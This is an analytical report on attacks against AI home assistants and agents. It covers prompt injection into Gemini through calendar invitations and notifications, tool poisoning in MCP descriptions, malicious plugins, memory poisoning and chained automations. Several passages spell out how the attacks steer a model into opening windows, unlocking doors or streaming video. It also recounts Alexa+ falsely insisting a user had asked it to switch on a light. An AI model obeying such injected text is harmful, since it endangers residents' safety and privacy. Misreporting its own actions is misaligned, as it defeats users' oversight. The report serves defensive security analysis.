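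People ask about their calendar and say thank you many times a week, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade the victim to do anything unusual. Nassi and colleagues classify the attack as "1/2-click", halfway between one that needs a click and one that needs none. The delay also hides the cause, because the victim sees a window open after saying something unrelated to windows.

Gemini could open other apps on an Android phone, so the researchers used the same kind of invitation to make it join a Zoom meeting and stream video of the user. They also made it open a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location, and send the titles of the user's meetings to a server they controlled.

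The evidence consists of published instructions and videos. These show that the attacks worked, but Nassi and colleagues give no success rates, so it is unclear how often Gemini followed the instructions. They count 14 attack scenarios, although for phishing, disinformation and a self-spreading worm they argue from other demonstrations rather than describing new ones. Both the paper and the study's website give the window instruction in place of the one for the lights, presumably because of a copying mistake. The video is therefore the only evidence for the attack on the lights.

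Google's statement, which the paper reprints, oddly calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers filmed the attacks and Google took them seriously enough to add several defences before publication.

None of the demonstrations opened a front door, perhaps because Google had restricted Gemini's control of most of them. In November 2024 Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted Google's limits for Gemini's Home extension. It couldn't perform some actions on locks, doors, gates, garage doors and cameras, but could control the climate and window coverings. Willison expected security researchers to have "a lot of fun" with the extension. Google sorted devices by type and treated doors, but not window coverings, as security devices, although a burglar can enter through an open ground-floor window almost as easily as through a door.

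### Why separate agents did not help

Google had anticipated part of this problem. Gemini had a separate agent for each service, such as the calendar, e-mail and Google Home, and a coordinating model that talked to the user and decided which agent to call. Only the coordinating model could start another agent. Each agent returned only its result and did not share its working text.

The attacker got around these rules without breaking them. The rules should stop a malicious calendar entry from reaching the Google Home agent, because the calendar agent can neither start that agent nor share its context with it. But the calendar agent returned a list of event titles to the one model that was allowed to start every agent, and one of those titles was the attacker's instruction.

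Google also blocked injected text from starting an unrelated agent immediately, but the delay bypassed this block. When the victim says "thanks", a new turn begins, in which the coordinating model is allowed to call any agent. The attacker's sentence is still in the conversation, where it now looks like an arrangement between Gemini and its user. The researcher Johann Rehberger had published this technique, known as delayed tool invocation, before Nassi and colleagues applied it to a home.

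Splitting up an assistant reduces the number of paths from outside text to devices only if the parts can't pass text to each other. In Gemini, the coordinating model passed text between all the parts, so the number of paths hardly fell. Google could have closed the path from event titles by having the calendar agent return only times, but users want to know what their appointments are. Nassi and colleagues still recommend isolation, in much the same form as the one they had bypassed. It can therefore only help in combination with the other defences they recommend.

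### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues rated each threat with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. Almost all their attacks have the same scores.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | A laptop is enough |
| Expertise | 2 | The attacker needs the skills of a computing graduate |
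| Window of opportunity | 3 | The attacker can try at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | The attacker needs the victim's e-mail address |
| Preparation time | 3 | Preparation takes less than a day |
| User interaction | 2 | The victim does something routine, such as asking about events |

The scores add up to 15, so the average is 15/6 = 2.5. Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely".

The researchers rate financial, operational, safety and privacy damage separately as negligible, minor, moderate, severe or critical, and take the highest of the four ratings as the attack's impact. They then use a matrix to combine impact with likelihood. A very likely attack is a high risk if its impact is moderate, a very high risk if it is severe and a critical risk if it is critical.

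Opening a window is rated a critical risk because someone could photograph the resident at home, which makes the privacy rating critical. A burglar could also climb in, but the safety rating is only severe, and on its own it would have made the overall risk very high, the next level down. Many residents would probably consider a burglary worse than being photographed.

The researchers rate switching on the boiler or the lights as having a moderate safety impact, which makes it a high risk. But their definition of moderate harm already lists a boiler and lights as examples, and their definition of severe harm lists an open window. The scale was therefore fitted to these attacks, and a different scale could give different labels.

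Small changes in likelihood matter less. If the victim's calendar rejected invitations from strangers, the score for window of opportunity could be lowered by a point. The average would then be 14/6, or about 2.33, which would lower the attack's likelihood to "likely". The risk rating for opening the physical window would drop to very high, while the ratings for the boiler and lights would remain high.

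The likelihood score measures how easy the attack is to attempt. It leaves out how often Gemini would obey, how many people would want to attack a given household, and how many homes have a window that Gemini can open. Readers who take "very likely" as a forecast will expect far more opened windows than the study supports.

The most quoted result is that 73 per cent of the threats pose a high to critical risk. In the paper's own list, four of the 14 threats are critical, two very high and four high, which makes 10 of 14, or 71 per cent. The 73 per cent figure probably comes from counting video streaming twice, because it has two entries in the summary table. That would make 11 of 15. With the recommended defences in place, the researchers rate every threat medium or below.

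### From invitations to notifications

Google's new defences stopped the delayed trigger in its original form. One of the three researchers, Or Yair, works for the security company SafeBreach. In SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), he reports that the old technique failed every time he tried it on Gemini's voice assistant for Android phones. He then found another way to reach the same windows, boiler and lights.

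This time the attacker's text arrived in a notification. Gemini can read out notifications on Android, so any app that can display one there, such as WhatsApp, Slack or the phone's text messaging app, could deliver the text. Calendars have a setting for invitations from strangers, but people generally want messages from new numbers to get through because they could be from couriers or plumbers.

Yair had no access to Google's code, so he worked out how its new check operated by trial and error. The check seemed to compare the user's "yes" with what Gemini had just said, and to allow a sensitive action only if the answer made sense. He got past it by making the record show that the user had agreed to open the window, when the user thought they were answering a harmless question. The technique could also make lasting changes to the assistant's memory, which the calendar attack had not achieved.

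Voice assistants suit this kind of deception. When Gemini asks a question, it opens the microphone and waits, so the attacker can count on a reply. People also tend to use voice assistants when they can't look at the screen, such as when driving, so they can judge the exchange only by what they hear.

Yair's simplest attack didn't need any tools that control devices. He made Gemini announce a fake message and attribute it to a real contact, whose name Gemini had found in the waiting notifications. An attacker could presumably use this to fake a message from the owner's partner asking them to let a courier in. The owner would then unlock the door themselves, so limits on what the assistant is allowed to do with locks wouldn't help.

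SafeBreach reported the findings to Google on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its content classifier had dealt with them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the fix was on Google's servers, so owners had nothing to install, and that there is no evidence that anyone has used the technique in a real attack. SafeBreach has an interest in showing that such attacks matter, but Google's acknowledgement supports its account.

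The two studies share a researcher, a target and a set of outcomes, so they are not fully independent. Together, though, they show that within months of Google closing the first route, another gave the same result. Both attacks exploited the same underlying weakness, since Gemini handles a stranger's text and its user's request in one conversation.

### What a microphone and a camera pick up

Unlike an invitation or a notification, the sounds and images an assistant picks up from its surroundings have no sender whom a company could block. A microphone picks up the television, the neighbours and people talking to each other, and a camera picks up whatever is on a screen or a note on the fridge. Much of this comes from people who don't know that an assistant is there.

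Researchers were attacking voice assistants well before language models ran them. In 2017 the DolphinAttack study sent commands by ultrasound, which microphones can pick up but people can't hear. In 2019 the Light Commands team sent commands with a laser aimed at the microphone, even through a glass window. In 2022, according to Superinteressante's *Truque obriga Alexa a se auto-hackear*, University of London researchers connected to an Amazon smart speaker over Bluetooth and played commands through it. Alexa carried out the commands from its own loudspeaker, which could switch appliances on and off or unlock doors. Amazon released a fix, which the researchers considered insufficient.

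In all three attacks, the attacker needed equipment or a connection and had to reproduce a command that the assistant would recognise. An assistant that uses a language model can recognise a much wider range of phrases as commands. *AdaHome* (2026), a design for an assistant that runs on small local models, lists indirect commands that express a wish without naming a device, such as "I'm shivering", "I need some coffee to wake up" and "make sure nobody can get in".

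A good assistant should turn up the heating for someone who says the first of these. But people also say it on the phone, to each other and in films, and the third could come from a thriller. As assistants get better at picking up hints, more of what people say in a room looks like a request, and the words alone don't show whether it was one. Requiring a wake word filters out most of this speech, but it doesn't help when the assistant activates by mistake or when someone else speaks just after a real activation. BGR's *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* recalls a 2018 case in which, according to Amazon, the system mistakenly heard "Alexa" and "send message".

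### Seventeen clips

In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell a real command from something that only resembles one. Two researchers acted out scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. For each clip, the model received a possible action, such as switching off a light, and had to execute it, block it or ask the user.

The study scored 17 clips, and the assistant should not have acted in 14 of them. In some of these, people were talking to each other, and in others a television or screen produced something like a command. One showed a yoga pose that resembled a fall. The assistant should have acted in the other three. Two contained commands clearly addressed to it, and one showed a real fall, which should have triggered an alarm.

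Zhang and colleagues report an unsafe-execution rate, which is the share of the 14 no-action clips on which a system acted, and a safe-completion rate, which is the share of the three other clips on which it acted. The table gives the counts behind these rates for some of the systems. The vision model is a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, and the audio-visual model, Omni, has seven billion parameters.

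| System | Acted when it shouldn't (of 14) | Acted when it should (of 3) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always block | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| Rule-based detectors | 14 | 3 | 17.6% |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 | 76.5% |
| Vision model with speech transcript | 4 | 0 | 58.8% |
| Audio-visual model | 1 | 0 | 5.9% |
| Three specialist roles | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| Arbitration between models | 1 | 1 | 64.7% |

The first row shows why accuracy was a misleading measure. A program that ignores its input and always blocks is right on 14 of 17 clips, or 82.4 per cent. The most accurate real system, in which the model judged each case in three separate roles, got the same score. It did so by blocking everything, including the alarm for the fall, which made it no more useful than having no assistant.

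Accuracy was also misleading for the audio-visual model, but here it made the model look worse than it was. The model asked the user on 16 of the 17 clips, and asking counted as correct on only one. On all three clips that called for action, it asked rather than refused, so an owner who answered "yes" might still have got the light switched off. But asking wouldn't help someone lying unconscious on the floor, and few people would keep an assistant that asks about nearly everything it hears. The model also doesn't seem to have been consistently cautious, because its decision changed on 16 of the 17 clips when the researchers repeated the test with different random seeds.

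The result for rule-based detectors is weaker than it looks because Zhang and colleagues didn't run any. Instead, they noted what a conventional detector would do with each clip, such as act on a wake word that came up in conversation. They had written a cue of this kind into every scene, so they counted the detectors as acting on all 14 no-action clips, although a real detector would miss some cues.

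This also undermines the study's main recommendation, to combine detectors with models. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a perfect selector, which always knew whether to trust the detectors or the vision model, would be right on 94.1 per cent of the clips, though they acknowledge that they haven't built one. But a perfect selector between "always act" and "always block" would be right on 100 per cent, and neither of those rules needs a camera, a microphone or a model. The 94.1 per cent comes almost entirely from the selector's perfect knowledge. Using a motion sensor to detect falls and a model to weed out false alarms may still be a good idea, but this calculation doesn't support it.

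The sample is also very small. A model that acts on 63 per cent of genuine requests in the long run would still miss all three in the test about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so missing all three is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a model that works more often than not. Similarly, a model that acted on none of the 14 other clips could still have a true unsafe-execution rate of up to about 19 per cent. These calculations also assume that the clips are a random sample of life at home, but the researchers wrote them to be difficult. Testing more models doesn't make the sample of genuine requests any larger, because they all saw the same three clips.

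The vision model is probably over-cautious, at least on these clips, since it acted on none of the three in any of five repeated runs. The study didn't test Gemini for Home or Alexa+, so it is unknown whether commercial assistants are over-cautious too.

With a transcript of the speech, the vision model wrongly acted on four clips, compared with none or one without it, a difference that deserves a larger test. The researchers blame noisy transcripts. Another possible reason is that a transcript leaves out much of what people use to tell who is being addressed, such as the direction of a voice and the flat sound of a television. The model in Home Assistant's voice assistant also works from a transcript, so it would lack the same cues. Adding video frames didn't help either. With 64 or more frames per clip, each frame had less detail, and the vision model acted on an on-screen or spatial cue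 that it had previously ignored.

### Whose command counts

An assistant that could always tell when someone was addressing it would still need to know whether that person was allowed to give the command. A guest, for example, might deliberately ask it to unlock the front door without having permission to open it.

Each person in a home can have different permissions. Suppose the parents may control the lights, heating, front door and cameras, a visiting friend may control the lights and heating, and a ten-year-old may control only the lights. To serve everyone, the assistant needs credentials for everything that any of them may control, which here means all four. If it can't tell the speakers apart, it gives each of them all of these permissions, so the friend can also control the front door and cameras, and the child can control those and the heating. The assistant is then a confused deputy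 again, even without an attacker.

Current tests of home assistants largely leave out whether a command came from the user. *SMH-Bench* instructs models to act if they can infer a single device, function and setting from a request, and to ask if the target is unclear. The place where the request entered the home counts only as a clue to what it means. In a house with one front door, "unlock the front door" is a clear request whoever says it. This rule is reasonable for a test of comprehension, but a product that followed it would also obey a clear request from a burglar.

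Voice recognition, which Google already offers for spoken searches of camera history, would help with the friend and the child if it recognised them reliably. But it wouldn't have stopped either attack on Gemini, because the account's owner said the "thanks" and the "yes". It would have correctly identified the owner as the speaker without detecting that the instruction to open the window came from someone who had never been in the room.

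People with equal rights over a device can also give conflicting commands. If one resident wants the bedroom at 17 degrees and the other wants it at 21, the assistant will presumably obey whoever spoke last. PromptShield Home has only one clip in which occupants conflict, and it accepts either asking or doing nothing as a response. Accepting either is sensible for a thermostat, but the software can't resolve the residents' disagreement and probably shouldn't try to.

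The problem is harder when the attacker is the person with the most authority over the system. Nassi and colleagues include among their possible attackers a spouse who wants to know the victim's location. That spouse may also be the person who set up the devices and administers the account. A permission check would then accept the spouse's commands, and the system would not classify watching the victim through the hall camera as an intrusion.

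No rule will suit every household, but an assistant should decide whether to obey a request more by the harm a mistake could cause than by how clear the request is. A guest who is wrongly refused a light can use the wall switch, but nobody can undo wrongly unlocking the door or showing a camera's recordings. The assistant could accept anyone's request for the light and require an identified resident for the door. People should always be able to leave the house without the assistant, since a guest may need the door in a fire.

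### Attacks outside the laboratory

Nobody seems to have documented an injected instruction that operated devices in an ordinary household. In 2025, Engadget described indirect prompt injection attacks as "exceedingly rare" but difficult to defend against, and quoted Google's Andy Wen, who expected the problem to be "with us for a while". BGR's July 2026 overview describes a series of past hacks of Amazon's devices but no widely known, unpatched way to take over current ones remotely.

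The newest assistants have also had little public testing. The published attacks on Gemini targeted its web and phone versions and the older Google Assistant, and no comparable test of Gemini for Home's speakers or of Alexa+ appears to have been published. Google and Amazon may well test these products internally, but outsiders cannot tell whether the products resist such attacks or whether nobody has tried very hard to attack them.

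The lack of known victims is mildly reassuring. A criminal who can manipulate an assistant usually has more to gain from the victim's e-mail than from the boiler, and a burglar would have to be outside at the right moment. But stalkers and former partners have different motives and know where the victim lives, and their invitations are the most likely to reach the victim.

Victims might also not recognise an attack. In January 2026, Android Authority's *Alexa Plus attempts to gaslight user* described a Reddit post by someone whose assistant had switched on a light unprompted. When the user asked why, Alexa+ replied that they had requested it at 8:38 pm, and maintained this even after acknowledging that its routine logs showed no such command. This is one person's account, and the most likely explanation is an ordinary model error. But Alexa+ might have given the same answer if a sentence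 in a message had triggered the light.

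## Third-party skills, plugins and tool servers

Researchers who attacked Gemini had to send the victim a message and wait for the assistant to read it. A plugin's publisher can reach the assistant more easily, because the owner installs the plugin on purpose and the assistant then typically includes the plugin's text in every prompt.

### What an owner has to trust

Suppose someone adds a weather plugin to an assistant that can also operate their front-door lock. They have to trust the plugin's publisher, its code, the description the model reads and any later updates. If the forecasts come from a remote server, they also have to trust whoever runs it. A store can check some of this before listing the plugin.

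| What the owner trusts | What a store can check | What a store can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Identity documents or control of a web domain | A dishonest publisher, or a later sale to one |
| Code | All of it, if it runs on the owner's machine | Behaviour that starts later or only in some homes |
| Description | The full text | How a given model will read it beside other tools |
| Updates | Each new version, if publishers must submit it | Changes that arrive from a server without a new version |
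| Remote server | Its answers during the review | The code behind those answers, then and later |

The description is unusual to review because, as *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes, the model treats it as trusted context. A reviewer can read all of it but can't test it with every model and set of tools that owners might have.

The risk from a plugin also depends on where it runs. A plugin on a remote server receives only what the model sends it, such as the name of a town, but the store can't inspect the server's code. A store can inspect a plugin that runs on the owner's computer, but such a plugin can do more damage if the review fails. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious tools, points out that a local plugin inherits the agent's access to files, including stored passwords and tokens.

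### Skills with borrowed names

Amazon faced these problems before language models ran its assistant. Alexa lets other companies and hobbyists publish voice programs called skills, which users open by saying the skill's name. Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, used 11,460 speech samples to find words that Alexa consistently misheard as the same other words. An attacker could publish a skill under the misheard version of a popular skill's name and get some of its users. *SkillFence* (2022) describes someone who says "open Fitbit" and gets a malicious skill called Phitbit. Kumar and colleagues could also target the attack at particular groups of speakers.

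Another variant exploited polite phrasing. *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (2018) explains that a skill called "Capital One Please" could be opened by customers of the bank Capital One who said "please", and could then ask for information they would give only to their bank.

Alexa enabled some skills when someone said their names, so a victim could start the wrong skill without installing it. Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2021) dates this automatic activation to 2017, before which users had to agree to each skill. According to *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2019), Alexa also accepted several skills with the same name, so a name did not reliably identify which skill would start. *SkillVet* (2021) compared skill names by spelling and sound in five English-speaking markets and found many that were very similar. Some of these similarities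 were probably innocent, because there are few obvious names for skills that do the same thing, such as telling cat facts. This makes it hard for a store to reject names for being too similar.

Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021) tested Amazon's review more directly in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* They collected 90,194 skills from Alexa skill stores in seven countries and published some of their own. They found that a publisher could release a skill under any company's name. After approval, the publisher could also change the code on its own server so that the skill asked users for information it hadn't requested during the review. The researchers also found that 23.3 per cent of the skills that used Alexa's permission system to access sensitive data didn't fully disclose which data they used.

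Threatpost (2021) reported that Amazon dismissed the security claims. The study partly supports Amazon, since it found no substantial real-world abuse of skill squatting. But the researchers got their own skills through the review, which shows that it had gaps.

A fake bank skill on a voice assistant could trick people into revealing a password, but it could not directly use another skill's access to a door lock. A malicious plugin for a language model may be able to use another tool's access directly, because the model reads the descriptions of all its tools together.

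### Instructions in a tool's description

The weather plugin and the door lock in a hypothetical household can illustrate how this works. The household's assistant is an application that connects to tool servers over MCP.

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model in the description of a plugin's tool. For example, when an application connects to a weather plugin's server, it receives the forecast tool's description and copies it into the prompt. The description includes instructions for requesting a forecast, but also an instruction to unlock the back door first. The owner, who has probably seen only the plugin's name and a short summary, asks whether it will rain. If the model follows the description, it calls the lock tool using the assistant's permission, which the weather plugin doesn't have, then calls the forecast tool and answers the owner's question.

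A tool's description can also change how the model uses a different tool. Suppose the weather plugin's description includes an instruction to unlock the back door a minute after locking it in frost, supposedly to keep the bolt from freezing. When the owner asks the assistant to lock up for the night, the model also sends the unlock command. The forecast tool never runs, so the plugin's own records show nothing. To find the cause, the owner would have to read the description of every installed tool, including those that seem unrelated to doors.

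The third attack starts with an accurate description. The owner approves the plugin and uses it for months. Then the publisher sells it, or an intruder takes over the server, and the next time the application connects, it receives a new description that includes the instruction to unlock the door. An application that doesn't compare this with the approved version will load it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "rug pull". Lentzsch and colleagues found much the same weakness in Alexa skills, but here the new text goes to a model that can operate the lock. Signed tool definitions could reveal the change, but only if the application checks the signature.

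### Seven applications and four poisoned tools

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 57 threats to systems that use MCP and scores each one on five scales of up to 10 points. Tool poisoning scored 10 each for damage, number of users affected and ease of discovery, 9 for ease of exploitation and 7.5 for ease of repetition. Its total of 46.5 out of 50 counts as critical.

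A description changed after approval scored only 34.5, partly because it received 5 for damage. That damage score is hard to justify, because the changed description can contain the same instruction as one that was malicious from the start. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are subjective. Their damage scale also covers only data and computer systems, so it leaves out physical effects such as an unlocked door.

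Their experiment is more informative than the scores. In November 2025 they connected seven applications, most of them tools for programmers, to a malicious server on their own machine, then made ordinary requests such as adding 12 and 12. The adding tool's description included instructions for the model to read private files and pass their contents along in an extra field. Another tool was described as having priority over all others, so that it could record what the user asked for. In that case, one tool's description changed how the model used other tools. The table shows the number of applications with each result.

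| What the description asked for | Blocked | Partly blocked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private files and pass them on | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Run before other tools and record requests | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Show a link that hides its real address | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Download and run a script | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The applications blocked 16 of the 28 attacks, partly blocked seven and allowed five. Cursor, a program for writing code, allowed all four attacks, and Cline, an assistant for programmers, allowed one, in which it ran the script. But both programs ran the script only when "explicitly instructed", apparently by the user, so this result doesn't show that the description alone was enough to make them run it.

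Some of the successes are also weak evidence of defence. Two applications blocked the deceptive link only because they run in a text terminal, which can't hide an address behind other words. Conversely, Claude Desktop received a "partial" rating for the recording tool, although the tool never ran by itself.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. The experiment can't establish this, because the applications didn't all use the same model. Cursor used its default mix of several models, and Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also report one verdict for each combination without saying how many attempts they made, so some differences may be due to chance.

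According to the paper, three applications blocked the file test because the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused. Five of the seven applications didn't check descriptions when loading them. An owner who switched to a cheaper model might therefore lose most of the protection without noticing any change in the application.

Older models, at least, can't be relied on to refuse these attacks. Huang and colleagues cite MCPTox, a test with 1,312 malicious cases built on 45 live servers. The attacks succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable model, and every model refused less than 3 per cent of them. Newer models may do better, and the seven applications have also changed since November 2025.

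None of Huang and colleagues' tests involved a household device. A model might be easier to fool in a home, because people do ask home assistants to unlock doors, whereas reading a secret file in order to add two numbers is plainly odd. But developers may have trained newer models to be careful with locks. Finding out would require running the same experiment with a lock tool.

### Malicious code behind an honest description

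A plugin can also attack the household without misleading the model. In the same illustration, the owner asks about rain, the model correctly calls the forecast tool, and the plugin returns an accurate forecast. Meanwhile, the plugin's code searches the computer for the token that gives access to the hub and sends the token to the publisher. The next day, the publisher uses it to unlock the door.

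If malicious code in a plugin steals an access token, a more cautious model wouldn't help, because nothing suspicious appears in the prompt. Removing the agent's tool for controlling a lock doesn't limit what an attacker can do with the stolen token. The owner's best protection is for someone to find the malicious code before the plugin reaches the store.

Hu and colleagues tested how well automatic scanners detect malicious programs. They had language models write small programs, each with one of 13 malicious behaviours, such as sending files to a remote server, misusing stored credentials or encrypting files. A checking program ran each one with fake data to confirm that it worked. It also rejected programs too similar to earlier ones, since a scanner could otherwise recognise them all after seeing one.

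To measure similarity, the checker broke each program into structural pieces, such as a condition together with the commands that depend on it. If *A*ₛ and *B*ₛ are the numbers of times that piece *s* occurs in programs *A* and *B*, their similarity is

*J*(*A*, *B*) = Σₛ min(*A*ₛ, *B*ₛ) / Σₛ max(*A*ₛ, *B*ₛ).

The checker rejected anything with a similarity above 0.7. This limit is fairly lenient, because two programs of ten pieces each could share eight and still pass, with a similarity of 8/12, or about 0.67. In practice, the average similarity stayed below 0.45 for every behaviour in the main tests.

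This produced 1,300 malicious programs, 100 for each behaviour. Hu and colleagues then hid such programs in 5,727 real tools from public listings, at points where the code would always run. They tested 130 of the altered tools by hand, and all of them did both their advertised job and the damage. With four commercial models, a working malicious tool cost between 1.3 and 3.3 US cents, and the models' safety training didn't prevent any of the 13 behaviours.

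The false-alarm count uses 4,846 unaltered tools from 1,147 code repositories. The table gives results for four of the six scanners and for all six combined, averaged over the 13 behaviours. The combined result counts an alarm if any of the six scanners raises one.

| Scanner | Malicious programs missed | Altered tools missed | Honest repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | nearly 100% | 0% |
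| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| All six combined | 26% | 8% | 66% |

VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, was almost useless, presumably because nobody had seen this code before. The combined scanner missed few of the altered tools, but it flagged two thirds of the legitimate repositories. Two of the researchers inspected 200 flagged tools from the legitimate repositories and found nothing explicitly malicious, so most of these flags were false alarms.

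Hu and colleagues report that the combined scanner was 81.4 per cent accurate. Because 86 per cent of the samples were malicious, a scanner that flagged every sample would have been 86 per cent accurate.

Cisco's scanner looks worse on average but may be more useful to a plugin store. It detected about 86 per cent of the altered tools that sent the user's requests to a remote server and flagged only about seven harmless repositories. However, it missed every tool that inserted false records into a database. A store could use it to look for some kinds of data theft, but a clean result would not mean that a plugin was safe.

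Yang and colleagues built Tencent's scanner, and its weak results partly reflect a difficulty they describe. Some of an agent's weaknesses appear only while it is running, so reading the code can't reveal them. The scanner also uses a language model to read plugins, so a plugin could contain text written to make the model approve it. Yang and colleagues therefore treat everything they scan as untrusted.

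The study used synthetic data, and none of the 13 behaviours sends a command to a household device. The closest is misuse of stored credentials, in which a tool calls another service with a stolen key. That service could be a home hub, but Hu and colleagues didn't test one.

### OpenClaw on a home computer

Many of these risks could affect real homes through OpenClaw, a framework that some people run alongside their home automation. Its small core handles planning, memory and execution, and third-party skills add most other abilities.

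*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses OpenClaw's security on the assumption that the core, the computer, the operating system and the model are trustworthy, but that a skill's publisher may not be. These assumptions are optimistic for a home computer that also runs games and old software. Even under these assumptions, a malicious skill replaced a legitimate one without warning. The user made a harmless request and received output the attacker had chosen.

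Deng and colleagues also criticise OpenClaw for loading plugins without strictly checking that nobody has altered them. Users can switch off both plugin signature verification and the sandbox, which confines a program to a restricted part of the computer. If a heating skill can't reach the hub from inside the sandbox, switching the sandbox off may be the quickest way to get it working. A weather skill on the same computer might then be able to reach the hub's token too.

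The skill demonstration shows that this kind of takeover is possible in OpenClaw, but it doesn't measure how often such takeovers happen. The demonstration produced text on a screen, not a command to a device.

Figures about dangerous skills in general are easy to misread because a vulnerable skill is not necessarily malicious. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone else might exploit, like the coding flaws in ha-mcp, whereas a malicious skill is designed to do harm. Deng and colleagues cite an audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26 per cent of community-contributed skills. Hu and colleagues cite a separate survey that found malicious tools to be rare.

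Huang and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, 5.5 per cent of which showed tool poisoning. Someone who picked ten of those servers at random would have about a 43 per cent chance of including at least one that showed it (1 − 0.945¹⁰). The real risk to an owner is probably much lower, because most people pick popular plugins and some of the 5.5 per cent may be false alarms.

### What an open store costs

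People accept these risks because open plugins make it easier to connect assistants to devices. If five assistants each needed a separate connector for each of 40 device makers, developers would have to write 200 connectors. With a shared standard, each assistant and each maker adds support once, for a total of 45 implementations. Gaire and colleagues describe this as the main benefit of MCP. Open stores also help people whose devices no company supports any more. The owner of a discontinued heat pump, for example, may depend entirely on a plugin that another owner wrote.

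Reviewing all these plugins takes a lot of work. According to Hu and colleagues, the listing site mcp.so had more than 20,000 tools about a year after its launch, and SkillsMP had more than 934,000 within months. In a much smaller store with 10,000 plugins, 100 of them malicious, the combined scanner would flag about 92 malicious plugins and 6,500 benign ones at the rates in the table. At an hour per alarm, checking them would take one person nearly four years of full-time work, and the scanner would still miss about eight malicious plugins.

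A store could charge publishers fees or require proof of identity. This would deter some attackers, but also the volunteer with the heat pump, who earns nothing from the plugin. Gaire and colleagues point out that browser extension stores and the package registries npm and PyPI began with very open rules, but malicious packages later forced them to adopt stronger signing, publisher checks and reputation systems. Home Assistant's Marketplace lets owners add custom repositories, so even if its own rules were strict, owners would still decide for themselves whether to trust some plugins.

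A weather plugin may need as careful a review as a lock plugin. In the illustration, the harmful text came from the weather plugin and was dangerous only because a lock tool was in the same prompt. The store can't know which customers have that combination, so it falls to customers to keep the two apart. They could leave the weather plugin out of the assistant that controls the lock, and off the computer that stores the hub's token, and check the forecast on their phones instead.

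## Agents that remember, plan and write automations

Removing a weather plugin keeps its text out of future prompts, but it doesn't delete anything the plugin has already led the agent to save, such as a note in the agent's memory or an automation (a rule that the hub runs by itself whenever a particular event occurs).

A spoken command to turn off a lamp ends when the lamp is off, and the person who gave it is usually there to see the result. An agent that works unattended still has its access tokens overnight, so if it obeys an injected instruction then, the household may not find out for hours. The agent may also keep notes between conversations, so that people don't have to repeat which rooms they use or how warm they like them. Some agents, such as Google's Ask Home, can also write automations, which keep running after the agent has stopped. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez got their agent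 to write working automations in a live Home Assistant installation.

### How a false note outlives its message

Suppose a household's agent reads an e-mail from a stranger on Monday. The e-mail contains an indirect prompt injection that leads the agent to save a note saying that the family airs the kitchen by opening the window whenever they go out. The owner deletes the e-mail on Tuesday, but the note stays in the agent's memory. On Friday she tells the agent that she is leaving and asks it to do the usual things. The application adds the saved notes to the prompt, and the agent opens the window. Unless the memory records where each note came from, neither the model nor the owner can tell the stranger's note from the family's real preferences.

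The agent could instead have written an automation on Monday that opens the window at noon every day. The hub would then run the automation with its own access to the window, without a model having to read anything again. The table shows what would happen to each if the owner tried to clean up.

| What the owner does | False note | Unwanted automation |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the e-mail | Stays | Keeps running |
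| Starts a new conversation | Stays, and the agent may read it again | Keeps running |
| Switches to another model | Stays if the application stores it | Keeps running |
| Revokes the agent's token | Stays, but the agent can't act on it through the hub | Keeps running |
| Removes the agent and its data | Disappears | Keeps running |

Revoking the token would stop the agent from writing more automations, but someone would still have to find and delete the ones it had already written.

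A lasting note also makes an unreliable attack more likely to succeed eventually. Suppose the agent reads the note once a day and has a 10 per cent chance of acting on it each time. If each day is independent, the chance that it opens the window at least once in 30 days is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent.

SafeBreach's attack through phone notifications could make lasting changes to Gemini's memory, so memory tampering has been shown on a commercial assistant, though only in a test. The research on device automations covers a different problem, in which rules that owners have installed trigger each other. An attack would combine the two if a stranger's message planted a note in the assistant's memory that later led it to operate a window, or if the message led it to create a new automation. Such an attack is plausible, but every step would have to work, and evidence for one step doesn't show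 that the whole sequence would succeed.

Developers can limit how long a false note lasts. One of the agents that Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez built keeps at most three notes about its own mistakes and starts each task with an empty memory. A planted note would disappear when the task ended, along with anything useful the agent had learned about the family.

### From the heater to the window

An attacker may be able to control a device without having access to it. *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (Ding and Hu, 2018) describes a home in which one app controls a heater and another opens the windows when the house gets too warm, so anyone who can keep the heater on for long enough can open the windows.

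Suppose an agent has a tool for the heater, but neither a tool nor token permission for the window. The owner has a rule that opens the window when the room goes above 30 °C. While she is out, an attacker gets the agent to turn the heater up. If the room starts at 21 °C and warms by three degrees an hour, the hub opens the window a little over three hours later. The hub records a valid heater command from the agent, followed by a valid window command from the owner's rule.

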